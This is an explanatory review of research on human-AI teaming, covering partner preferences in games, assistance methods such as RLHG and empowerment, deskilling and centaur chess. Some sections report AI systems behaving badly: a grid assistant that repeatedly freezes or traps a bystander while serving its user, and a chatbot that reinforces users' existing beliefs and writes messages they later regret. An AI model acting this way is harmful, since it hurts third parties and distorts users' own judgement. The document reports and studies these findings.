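The researchers analysed results from 287 people recruited online. Each played three-minute rounds with two of the agents, once with at most 5 targets in the arena and once with at most 15. They then chose which of the two they preferred. Everyone received $5 regardless of their score. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the alternative.

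| Agent | Up to 5 targets (%) | Up to 15 targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Omit | 65 | 62 |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67 | 44 |
| Divide | 49 | 68 |
| Delay | 50 | 54 |
| Ignorant | 20 | 23 |

Ignorant scored more than any other agent in both conditions, and people scored least when they played with it. With up to 5 targets, Ignorant's team still had the highest total, so most people turned down the partner with the best team result. But they gave up little if they chose Omit, whose team scored almost as much. With up to 15 targets, Omit's team scored slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance.

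Mayer and colleagues then used the differences between each pair of agents to predict people's choices. People tended to choose the agent whose score was closer to their own, and they minded being behind more than being ahead. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that often took targets they had already marked. Neither player's score had a clear effect of its own. However, the effects of the scores and the gap between them are hard to separate, because whenever the agent is ahead, the gap is its score minus the person's.

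In direct comparisons, people seemed to want more than equal scores. When targets were scarce, people scored more with Delay than with any other agent, yet 77% of those who compared it with Omit preferred Omit. When targets were plentiful, people scored most with Bottom-Feeder, but 84% preferred Omit, and they rated Bottom-Feeder the least competent of the five agents. Each comparison involved only about 29 people, but the results suggest that people want a strong partner to stay out of their way without holding back its ability. One participant said that a considerate agent "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

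### Liking and winning in Hanabi

In the target game, the person can ignore the agent and still score, but Hanabi players can't see their own cards, so they depend on their partner's hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two agents without telling them which was which. One agent, SmartBot, followed hand-written rules, and the other had learned through Other-Play, a training method designed for cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

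Teams with the learned agent and teams with SmartBot did not differ significantly in score, but people clearly preferred SmartBot and said they trusted and understood it more. Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with the learned agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the learned agent, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

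Experienced players rated the learned agent lower than novices did. They may have expected familiar conventions, but some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard a particular card, which a person can't know without watching the agent for a long time. The agent could also fail to act on people's hints. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

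This result doesn't mean that people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Three had trained with off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. They were among the best-liked agents, and one of them also had the highest score of all eight when it played with a copy of itself.

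Each participant played four games with each of two agents, the first as practice, and rated both on teamwork, trust and predictability. The researchers compared these ratings with the team's score and with measures they had taken when the agents played with each other. The table leaves out an agent that played at random.

| Measure | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How strongly one player's move is linked to the other's next move | 0.33 |
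| Variety of the agent's moves | 0.30 |
| Score with agents trained by the same method (learned agents only) | 0.23 |
| Score with the human participants | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of agent | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| How often it discards a card it knows it could play | −0.20 |

People gave somewhat higher ratings to agents with which they scored well, but two measures of the agents' behaviour predicted the ratings better. Even the best predictor accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings. The measures from AI-only games have just one value per agent, and there were only seven agents, so it is hard to tell which characteristic people were responding to. Siu and colleagues doubt that the preference for varied moves would carry over to other tasks. On a production line, for example, people might want a partner that always does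 the same thing.

Participants could also press a button whenever they found a move questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent knew the card was unplayable. In 13% of the cases where they pressed it after a discard, the agent knew it could have played the card. Most of the questioned moves were therefore not obvious mistakes of these kinds. Some may have been bad for other reasons, but others may have been good moves whose purpose the person couldn't see. Siu and colleagues compare such moves to move 37 in the Go match between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake. They suggest that designers have agents explain their reasoning beforehand or train them to avoid such moves, though avoiding them could make a strong partner weaker.

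Whether a partner is human may matter less than how it behaves. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated the cooperativeness of the person at 4.1, the rule-based agent at 3.7 and the learned agent at 2.4. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, so it was poorly prepared to play with people.

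### What changes when people can set the partner's behaviour

Another way to make a partner easier to work with is to let people adjust it. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained agents for Overcooked with adjustable preferences. During training, the agent's reward is

R + ω₁d + ω₂o + ω₃p,

where R is the team's usual reward and d, o and p are 1 when the agent delivers a dish, puts an onion in the pot or puts soup in a dish, and 0 otherwise. The weights ω change at random from game to game, and the agent can see them, so it learns to behave differently for each combination. A person can later set a weight to −1 to discourage a behaviour, 0 to leave it neutral or 1 to encourage it.

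In the main experiment, 116 people received a bonus for every dish delivered. They played with three versions of the same agent: one whose settings they chose, one with random settings they could see but not change, and one with random settings they could not see. After each round, they rated the agent on a 21-point scale. The table shows how each factor changed the ratings when the other factors, including the score, stayed the same.

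| Factor | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but fixed settings, compared with hidden ones | +1.76 | +0.39 (could be chance) | +0.18 (could be chance) |
| Settings chosen by the person, compared with hidden ones | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the settings made the partner more predictable, but only controlling them led people to rate it as clearly more enjoyable and effective. Control raised these two ratings slightly more than one additional dish did, so the score also mattered a great deal, unlike in the target game. Control also raised people's expectations. They marked a partner down more for seeming to depart from its settings if they had chosen those settings themselves.

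Participants could choose their partner for the final round, and most chose the controllable one. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value predictability. But participants may also have wanted a clear division of labour, or not have known after only a few rounds which settings scored best. The study shows what control adds to a partnership, but it did not establish whether the agent was better at the game than its partners, so we can't infer from it how much people would want to control a partner who is clearly better than they are.

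### Predictability, fairness, a role or the lead?

Predictability seems to matter most when people have to interpret what their partner does. This explains much of the Hanabi results, but not why people rejected Ignorant in the target game. They said they understood its intentions about as well as the other agents', but they still didn't want to play with it.

A concern for fairness could explain why people preferred agents with scores close to their own. In another experiment, programs made decisions on people's behalf. Individual gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather play themselves. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests a similar reason for these results. But if fairness were the main concern, Delay should have been more popular than Omit, since the researchers designed Delay's pauses to reduce the difference in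 performance.

The preference for Omit makes more sense if people want a role of their own. Omit works at full speed but never takes a target the person is pursuing, so the person's choices still count. Attig and colleagues argue that to feel part of a team, people must experience themselves, and not only their partner, as contributing. A stronger partner doesn't necessarily take this away. *The New Social Image* (2026) cites one study in which people felt more ownership of their work because AI built on their ideas, and another in which they felt less because it reduced their creative role.

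People may also want to lead. *Controllable Complementarity* and *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) both support this. In the second study, people felt more in control when the robot helped less, although its arm then took a longer path. With more help, the path was sometimes close to the best possible and people's sense of control stayed above the neutral point, so a sense of control and an efficient path can be partly compatible.

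However, people don't always insist on leading. In *Human Tool* (2026), an AI agent organised the work and called on people when it needed them, mostly for their preferences, choices and knowledge. People produced better results on a planning task and a creative task than under the alternative arrangement, and found the system easier to use. Many people may be happy to let an agent coordinate the work if they still make the decisions that depend on what they want.

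The evidence best fits this last explanation and the wish for a role, but the studies rarely separate the four explanations. An agent that takes a person's target is inconsiderate, but it is also harder to plan around and likely to widen the score gap. A cleaner test would vary one of these factors and hold the others constant, for example by having an agent score the same number of points without ever taking a target the person had marked.

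### Would people choose differently if more were at stake?

People often prefer the partner that gets better results, especially when the difference is large. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 48 of 66 participants ranked the highest-scoring of three agents first. Its teams scored 476 on average, against 370 for the next best. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) slowed its agents to a human pace and paid 119 people partly by performance. The best-scoring agent was also trusted more than one of the other two. In the target game, the difference between the best team and the runner-up was much smaller, so other considerations could determine which partner people preferred.

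Money may also affect the choice. In the target game, participants lost no money by preferring a weaker team. In the 2025 Hanabi study, participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, and the score still only weakly predicted their ratings. But a rating didn't commit them to playing with that agent again, so nobody had to give up money for a partner they liked. The final round of the Overcooked study came closer to a real choice because people received their bonus for that round too, though the amounts were small.

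*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain et al., 2026) studied bargaining, where each person has their own interests. Groups of three traded coloured chips with help from an AI system that bargained better than people. It could suggest offers, comment on a person's own offers or bargain on their behalf. Of the 243 participants, 44% preferred suggestions and 19% preferred to delegate the bargaining, although only delegating significantly raised the group's total gain. People often changed or ignored the system's suggestions and comments, which lost much of the benefit. But preferring suggestions was not necessarily a mistake, because part of the benefit of delegating went to others. When the system bargained for one player, it also raised the gains of players who weren't using it by 21.6%.

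Higher stakes could shift preferences in either direction. People who depend on a robot to eat may care more about getting the food than about who moves the fork, and in the feeding experiment described earlier, people did prefer the more helpful system. But someone who must answer for a medical decision may care more about being able to predict and overrule the machine. Siu and colleagues expect experts to be among the first to use such systems at work, so the experienced Hanabi players' dislike of the learned agent is relevant here.

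People playing a game for fun can also reasonably choose a more enjoyable partner over a more successful one. McDonald and Gonzalez point out that teams of only AI agents already outperform people at many tasks, so the reason to include a person in a low-stakes task may be that they enjoy it. Enjoyment is a weaker reason when other people depend on the result.

No participant in these experiments was both told how well each partner performed and made to bear a serious loss for choosing the weaker one. The experiments also lasted only minutes or hours, and most displayed the score. In many jobs, results take months to appear or are hard to attribute to one partner. People then have to judge a more capable teammate largely by how it behaves, so an agent that is pleasant to work with could keep its place even if its results are worse.

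## How can a stronger partner help without taking over?

In the target game described above, people turned down an agent that took targets they had already marked. An agent trained only on the team's score has little reason to avoid taking them. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a person and an agent on either side of an obstacle. The two need to get a coin, and only the agent can move the obstacle. It can push the obstacle toward the person and take the coin itself, or pull it aside and let the person take the coin.

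If the team earns 1 point whenever either partner gets the coin, the agent may learn either to take the coin itself or to let the person get it, because both plans earn the same. If the person is slower or sometimes misses the coin, training will favour the plan in which the agent takes it.

### Rewarding only the help

The obvious remedy is to add the person's own goals to the reward. The agent then maximises E[G + αGᴴ], where G is the total task reward, Gᴴ measures how far the person achieves their own goals, and α is the weight given to those goals. If the person wants to pick up the coin, letting them do so is now worth 1 + α instead of 1.

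However, people also achieve some of their goals without help. Suppose that the obstacle is already gone and the person is about to pick up the coin. An agent that merely stands nearby also receives the extra α, and may learn that standing nearby is useful. The method that Gao and colleagues propose, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), tries to prevent this in two stages:

1. The ordinary agent plays with a simulated person and doesn't learn. Meanwhile, a network learns to predict how much the person will achieve from each state s with this agent as a partner. This baseline is V₀(s).
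2. The agent then resumes training. The gain from an action a is Δ(s, a) = E[Gᴴ | s, a] − V₀(s), or what the person achieves after that action minus the baseline. A second network learns the average of the positive gains in each state. The agent learns to prefer actions that beat this average, and it still receives its usual reward for the task.

If the ordinary agent leaves the coin to the person one time in ten, the baseline is 0.1, and pulling the obstacle aside has a gain of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the obstacle is already gone and the person would get the coin anyway, the baseline is 1 and standing nearby has a gain of 0.

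In theory, subtracting a number that depends only on the state doesn't change which actions this kind of training favours on average. RLHG therefore probably helps by filtering out unhelpful actions and making training less noisy.

### Thirty players and four helpful teammates

Gao and colleagues tested the method in *Honor of Kings*, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. They first asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game. The most popular answer, ahead of winning, was a high "MVP score", which rates the player's own performance. Players also wanted to take part in team fights, have highlights such as defeating several opponents in a row, and collect resources.

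In simulated games, an agent trained on the simple sum of rewards followed the simulated person for the whole game, and its team won far less often than the ordinary agent's team. The RLHG agent also followed its partner more than the ordinary agent did, but its team won only slightly less often.

The 30 players then each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates. Half of the players were in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. The table shows their average results with the ordinary agent, which trained only to win, and with the RLHG agent.

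| Result | Top 1%, ordinary | Top 1%, RLHG | Top 30%, ordinary | Top 30%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Matches won (%) | 52 | 46.7 | 34 | 30 |

Weaker players with the RLHG agent had a higher MVP score than stronger players with the ordinary agent. The RLHG agent was creating opportunities for them, for example by leaving them a monster that the ordinary agent would have taken, so the higher score doesn't mean that they had become more skilled.

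Players won four to five percentage points fewer matches with the RLHG agent. If they divided their matches equally between the agents, each win rate is based on 150 matches, so a drop of this size could be chance. But the win rate also dropped slightly in the simulations, where each agent played 10,000 games. The players still rated the RLHG agent higher overall, and one said that it "frequently helps me do what I want to do". For people who care more about winning, the researchers added a setting that makes the agent help only when its team's prospects are good enough.

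### Measuring influence in bits

RLHG needs a list of the person's goals. An agent can do without one if it instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much their choices can influence what happens next. Formally, the empowerment of a person in state s is

max I(Aⁿ; S′ | s),

where Aⁿ is the person's next n actions and S′ is the state that follows them. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways in which the person could choose their actions.

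When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Suppose the person in the coin example can step left, right or forward, or stay put. While the obstacle is in front of them, trying to step forward has the same result as staying put, so they can reach three states and their one-step empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Once the agent pulls the obstacle aside, they can reach four states, and their empowerment rises to 2 bits. If they were boxed in on all sides, it would be 0.

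The maximum is hard to compute in realistic tasks, so researchers often use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the person's actual policy. If the person picks each of the four actions equally often, effective empowerment is still 2 bits. If they step forward 97% of the time and choose each of the others 1% of the time, it is only 0.24 bits, because their next move is almost certain. An agent that makes such a predictable move for them takes away little influence and gets them sooner to a point where they have a real choice.

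Because empowerment does not depend on the person's goals, it also gives useful and useless options equal weight, so a path to an empty corner counts as much as a path to the coin.

### A coding assistant that stops at the decision

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied this idea to an assistant that suggests code while a person types. Such assistants often guess wrong about what the programmer wants and write a long block that the programmer has to repair. The researchers trained theirs to write only the predictable part.

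They started from attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The solutions came from a language model, so the training needed no human feedback. For each one, the method picks a random point in the program and asks a second language model how likely the code after that point is. It then selects the longest continuation for which

−log₂ π̂(continuation | code so far) < η,

where π̂ is the probability according to the second model and η is a threshold. The assistant learns to write this continuation and nothing more.

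The version that people tested used η = 4, so the continuation as a whole must have a probability above 1/16, or 0.0625. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05. The first three together have a probability of 0.65, but adding the fourth reduces it to 0.03. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The connection to empowerment is approximate. The entropy, or unpredictability, of the programmer's next action sets an upper limit on its effective empowerment, and the method estimates this entropy from a single example. A programmer's choice can also be unpredictable but trivial, like a variable name, or predictable but wrong for the program.

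Eighteen people tried to solve a programming problem, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Both assistants were based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model. One had the new training, and the other was the original model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Trained to stop | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
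| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted (%) | 8.08 | 6.18 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

When people were asked which assistant they would enjoy using more, 78% chose the one trained to stop. More people also found its suggestions relevant (61%), but this could be due to chance. They accepted a larger share of its suggestions, but it made far fewer, so each person accepted about 17, compared with about 21 from the original model. People therefore seem to have preferred it because it interrupted them less and left them less to fix, not because it gave them more code.

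These results don't show whether people wrote better programs. To test that, Ellis and colleagues had a language model act as the programmer, and it succeeded more than twice as often with the new assistant as with the best alternative. Just limiting suggestions to ten tokens produced a similar acceptance rate with some models but a lower success rate, so the benefit didn't come only from shorter suggestions.

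### Helping one person at another's expense

In the *Honor of Kings* tests, each team had only one human player. With two, a monster the agent left to one would have been unavailable to the other. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this side effect of helping one person in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using a simulated user, an assistant that serves only the user, and a bystander who shares the space.

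Suppose the assistant can move a box out of the user's way, but only into the exit of a dead end where a bystander is standing. The user can then reach four states instead of three, a gain of 0.42 bits of empowerment. The bystander could previously leave or stay, which is 1 bit, but can now only stay, which is 0 bits. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment will move the box, although the two people together lose almost 0.6 bits.

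The researchers add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode and compare the total with the trained assistant to the total with one that acts at random. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, it has disempowered the bystander. They also prove that this must happen if the assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough that the bystander's losses outweigh its gains at other times.

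They tested this in 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which then reappears somewhere else. One type of assistant maximised the user's empowerment over the next three steps. The other inferred the user's goal and helped them reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment (%) | Infers the user's goal (%) |
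|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box at any time | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 | 96 |

The two weaker assistants did about equally well under either objective, but the objective made a large difference for the two stronger ones. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user, and when it maximised empowerment, it harmed the bystander less often than one that could only move nearby boxes. Greater ability can therefore reduce harm to others if the objective is suitable.

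When it could freeze the bystander, the assistant that inferred goals did so repeatedly whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation, by contrast, already models the bystander as moving at random, so an assistant using it has less to gain from stopping them.

The assistants also caused harm in less direct ways. One pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, then stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode because it couldn't pull the boxes back. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user.

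The last case shows that the rates depend on what the assistant is compared with. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so one that does nothing looks harmful by comparison. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which makes the comparison easier and may explain part of the low 27% figure.

The simplest solution is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In tests on 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. A designer also has to decide how much weight to give each person, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do. All the people in these tests were programs that didn't adapt to the assistant, whereas a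 real bystander might complain or move the box back.

### Handing decisions to a chatbot

In the grid, the assistant restricts what people can do. A chatbot can't block anyone's path, but it can mislead people or make decisions for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that

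- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are not authentically their own;
- their actions do not match their values.

This differs from empowerment measured in bits. Someone with many options is still disempowered in this sense if a chatbot has convinced them of something false. Letting a chatbot decide is not disempowering, as long as the result reflects what the person values.

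Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude to rate conversations. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000.

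In some conversations, people's later messages suggested that actual harm had occurred. There were signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions that didn't match the person's values in 0.018%, but no such signs for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people may not notice the harm or may never return to mention it.

Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. The chatbot distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with what people already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. When it took over actions, it typically wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, which the person then sent. Some regretted this, saying things like "it wasn't me".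 The coding assistant also writes on a person's behalf, but it learns to stop when the next step is hard to predict, whereas the chatbot's users delegated decisions that depend on their own values.

In most of these cases, people had asked for the verdict or the script. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were below average only when there were signs that people had already acted against their values or judgement. User approval is therefore a poor safeguard. The researchers also tested a model of the kind used to score a chatbot's answers during training, and it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

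In more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether the cause was a change in the chatbot, in who rated conversations, or in how willing people were to discuss personal problems. The results also come from one company's product and cover single conversations, so they don't show how often people rely on a chatbot over months.

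### Losing skill over time

Losing influence is different from losing skill. If an agent takes the coin, the person has no influence in that round but may be just as capable in the next. A student who asks a chatbot for every answer stays in control of the homework but may learn less. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, but they can get where they want to go with satellite navigation.

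Team results can hide a person's loss of skill. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, gives an example in which a person's score falls from 80 to 70 without AI and from 90 to 85 with it. The benefit of using AI appears to grow from 10 points to 15, although the team is getting worse. If the AI system alone scores 75 throughout, complementarity (the team's score minus the better of the two individual scores) stays at 10 points, so it doesn't reveal the decline either. Detecting the loss of skill requires testing the person without AI. Showing that AI caused it also requires a comparison with similar people who practised without AI.

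Liu, Christian and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the largest, one group worked on 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar that could supply the answers, and another group worked without it. Both groups then tried three more problems without AI. The AI group solved 71% of these and the other group 77%. The gap was larger in an earlier experiment, 57% compared with 74%, but its exclusion rules may have left weaker participants in the AI group. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse after AI help.

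In the largest experiment, the results depended on how people had used the AI:

| Group | Solved without AI (%) | Skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65 | 13 |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 76 | 5 |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 89 | 7 |
| No AI available | 77 | 7 |

All four groups scored similarly on a short test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and pay didn't depend on correct answers. The experiment therefore shows mainly that people who skip practice miss its benefits, not that they lose existing skills.

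A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Heydari describes, provides stronger evidence for the distinction between answers and hints because the researchers controlled the type of help. School students who practised maths with ordinary GPT-4 did better while they had it, but worse afterwards, than students who practised without it. A version that used teachers' input to guide students largely avoided the worse performance afterwards.

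Studies of other tasks mostly suggest the same thing. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for more AI help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, but also cites a study by Karny and colleagues that found neither a loss of skill nor lasting learning after AI help.

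There is less evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have, and most of the discussion concerns colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced such a system. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly.

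A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
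| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group. For the experienced doctors, a small loss is within the margin of error but one as large as in Poland is not, although the two studies counted different growths. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain, because three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The less experienced group was also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

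Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the risk would be greatest in clinics that use AI for some patients and not for others.

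## When does the weaker partner still improve the result?

Even a person who has kept all their skills may be far less accurate than their AI partner. Suppose an AI system gives the right answer in 95% of cases and a person in 70%, and their errors are independent. If the person has the final say, they can improve the result only when the AI system is wrong and they are right, which happens in 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% of cases. In 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of cases, the AI system is right and the person is wrong, so overriding it would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

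Only the AI system is right in 28.5% of cases, and only the person is right in 3.5%, so the person has about eight times as many chances to do harm by overriding as to do good (28.5 / 3.5 ≈ 8.1). Overriding therefore raises the team's accuracy only if the person is more than eight times as likely to override when only they are right as when only the AI system is right. Suppose they override in 80% of the cases where only they are right and in 5% of the cases where only the AI system is right. They correct 2.8% of all cases and spoil 1.4%, so the team's accuracy rises from 95% to 96.4%. If the AI system is right 99% of the time, the ratio is 29.7 / 0.7 ≈ 42, and a person with the same override rates lowers the team's accuracy from 99% to 98.1%.

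The ratio of cases the person could spoil to cases they could rescue equals the AI system's odds of being right divided by the person's, so it roughly doubles each time the AI system's error rate halves. The ratio would still be high if the two made very different mistakes. If the person were right in every case that the 95%-accurate system got wrong, they could rescue 5% of cases and spoil 30%, a ratio of six.

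People and AI systems often fail on the same questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, compared online participants with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, compared with about 15% if their errors had been independent. Always choosing correctly between the two answers would have given an accuracy of about 78%. The best method in the study, which chose between the answers by comparing each side's confidence, reached 69.3%. It gained so little partly because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

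Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But they improved mainly where the model's suggestions were correct, by adopting them. Where the suggestions were wrong, the improvement was small enough to be chance, so people seldom caught the model's mistakes.

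Seeing the AI system's answer can also make people's errors less independent of the system's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong answer. Experience reduced this effect but did not remove it. The team is more likely to notice an error if the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI system's.

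### What happened to mixed chess teams

Chess is the best-known case of people improving on machines that were already stronger than they were. In 1998 the former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a chess engine. "Freestyle" tournaments later admitted any combination of people and engines. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that mixed teams, known as centaurs, consistently won the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, although engines could by then beat any human player. (One winning entry was that of the chess computer Hydra, and it is unclear how much a person contributed to its moves.)

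The people in these teams were not always strong players. Two amateurs won the first tournament against a field that included grandmasters. Krakowski and others (cited by Shoresh and Loewenstein) compared the same players' results in ordinary and freestyle chess and found no correspondence. Successful centaurs seem to have been good at configuring engines, comparing their suggestions and knowing where each engine was weak.

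This advantage shrank as engines improved. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others thought it had mostly disappeared. In a large freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best human-engine team came third. One tournament doesn't settle the question, and Kasparov still said that year that a team with a good operator could beat the best machines.

There is little recent evidence either way. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 chess studies published since 2023 and found only seven that examined whether a human-AI team does better than its members do alone. They argue that a person who overrules a much stronger engine has fewer and fewer chances to improve its moves but can still spoil them, as in the arithmetic above. The person may still contribute in other ways, such as by choosing and tuning the engines before the game.

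Superhuman programs have weaknesses. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention unusual chess problems that people can reason out but that are difficult for engines. They also describe a Go program that researchers trained to beat a superhuman one, though people could easily beat the new program. A person could help an engine in such cases, but only by recognising the rare position in which it is about to fail.

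### A chooser that can see the future

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this problem of recognition. Their team consisted of Leela and a 1900-rated version of the human-like Maia, the two programs from the chess experiments described earlier. Neither searched ahead, and Leela made no allowance for its partner, unlike the skill-compatible agents in those experiments. When the two wanted different moves, a "manager" chose between them. The researchers compared three kinds of manager:

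- The expert is a strong version of the engine Stockfish, which picks whichever of the two moves it rates higher.
- The learned manager sees the position but not the proposed moves, and has learned from the results of earlier games which partner to trust in which positions.
- The oracle plays out the rest of the game after each proposed move, using an exact copy of the opponent, and picks the move that led to the better result.

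Each team played 1,000 games against another version of Stockfish. The table shows the average score per game when Maia and Leela were almost equally strong, with draws again counting as ½.

| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Expert that searches one step ahead | 0.48 |
| Expert that searches further ahead (best result) | 0.50 |
| Learned manager | 0.54 |
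| Oracle | 0.80 |

The strongest expert would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but as a manager it was only slightly better than a much weaker version. The researchers suggest that it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, and so chose moves that Maia and Leela couldn't follow up. The learned manager did better with much less chess knowledge because it had learned how this particular team usually performed.

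The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions and strengthened the opponent to match. At the smallest of three gaps in ability, both the expert and the learned manager still improved on Leela alone. At the two larger gaps, only the oracle did. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that even a much weaker human-like partner has a lot to contribute, in a few important decisions that are hard to identify.

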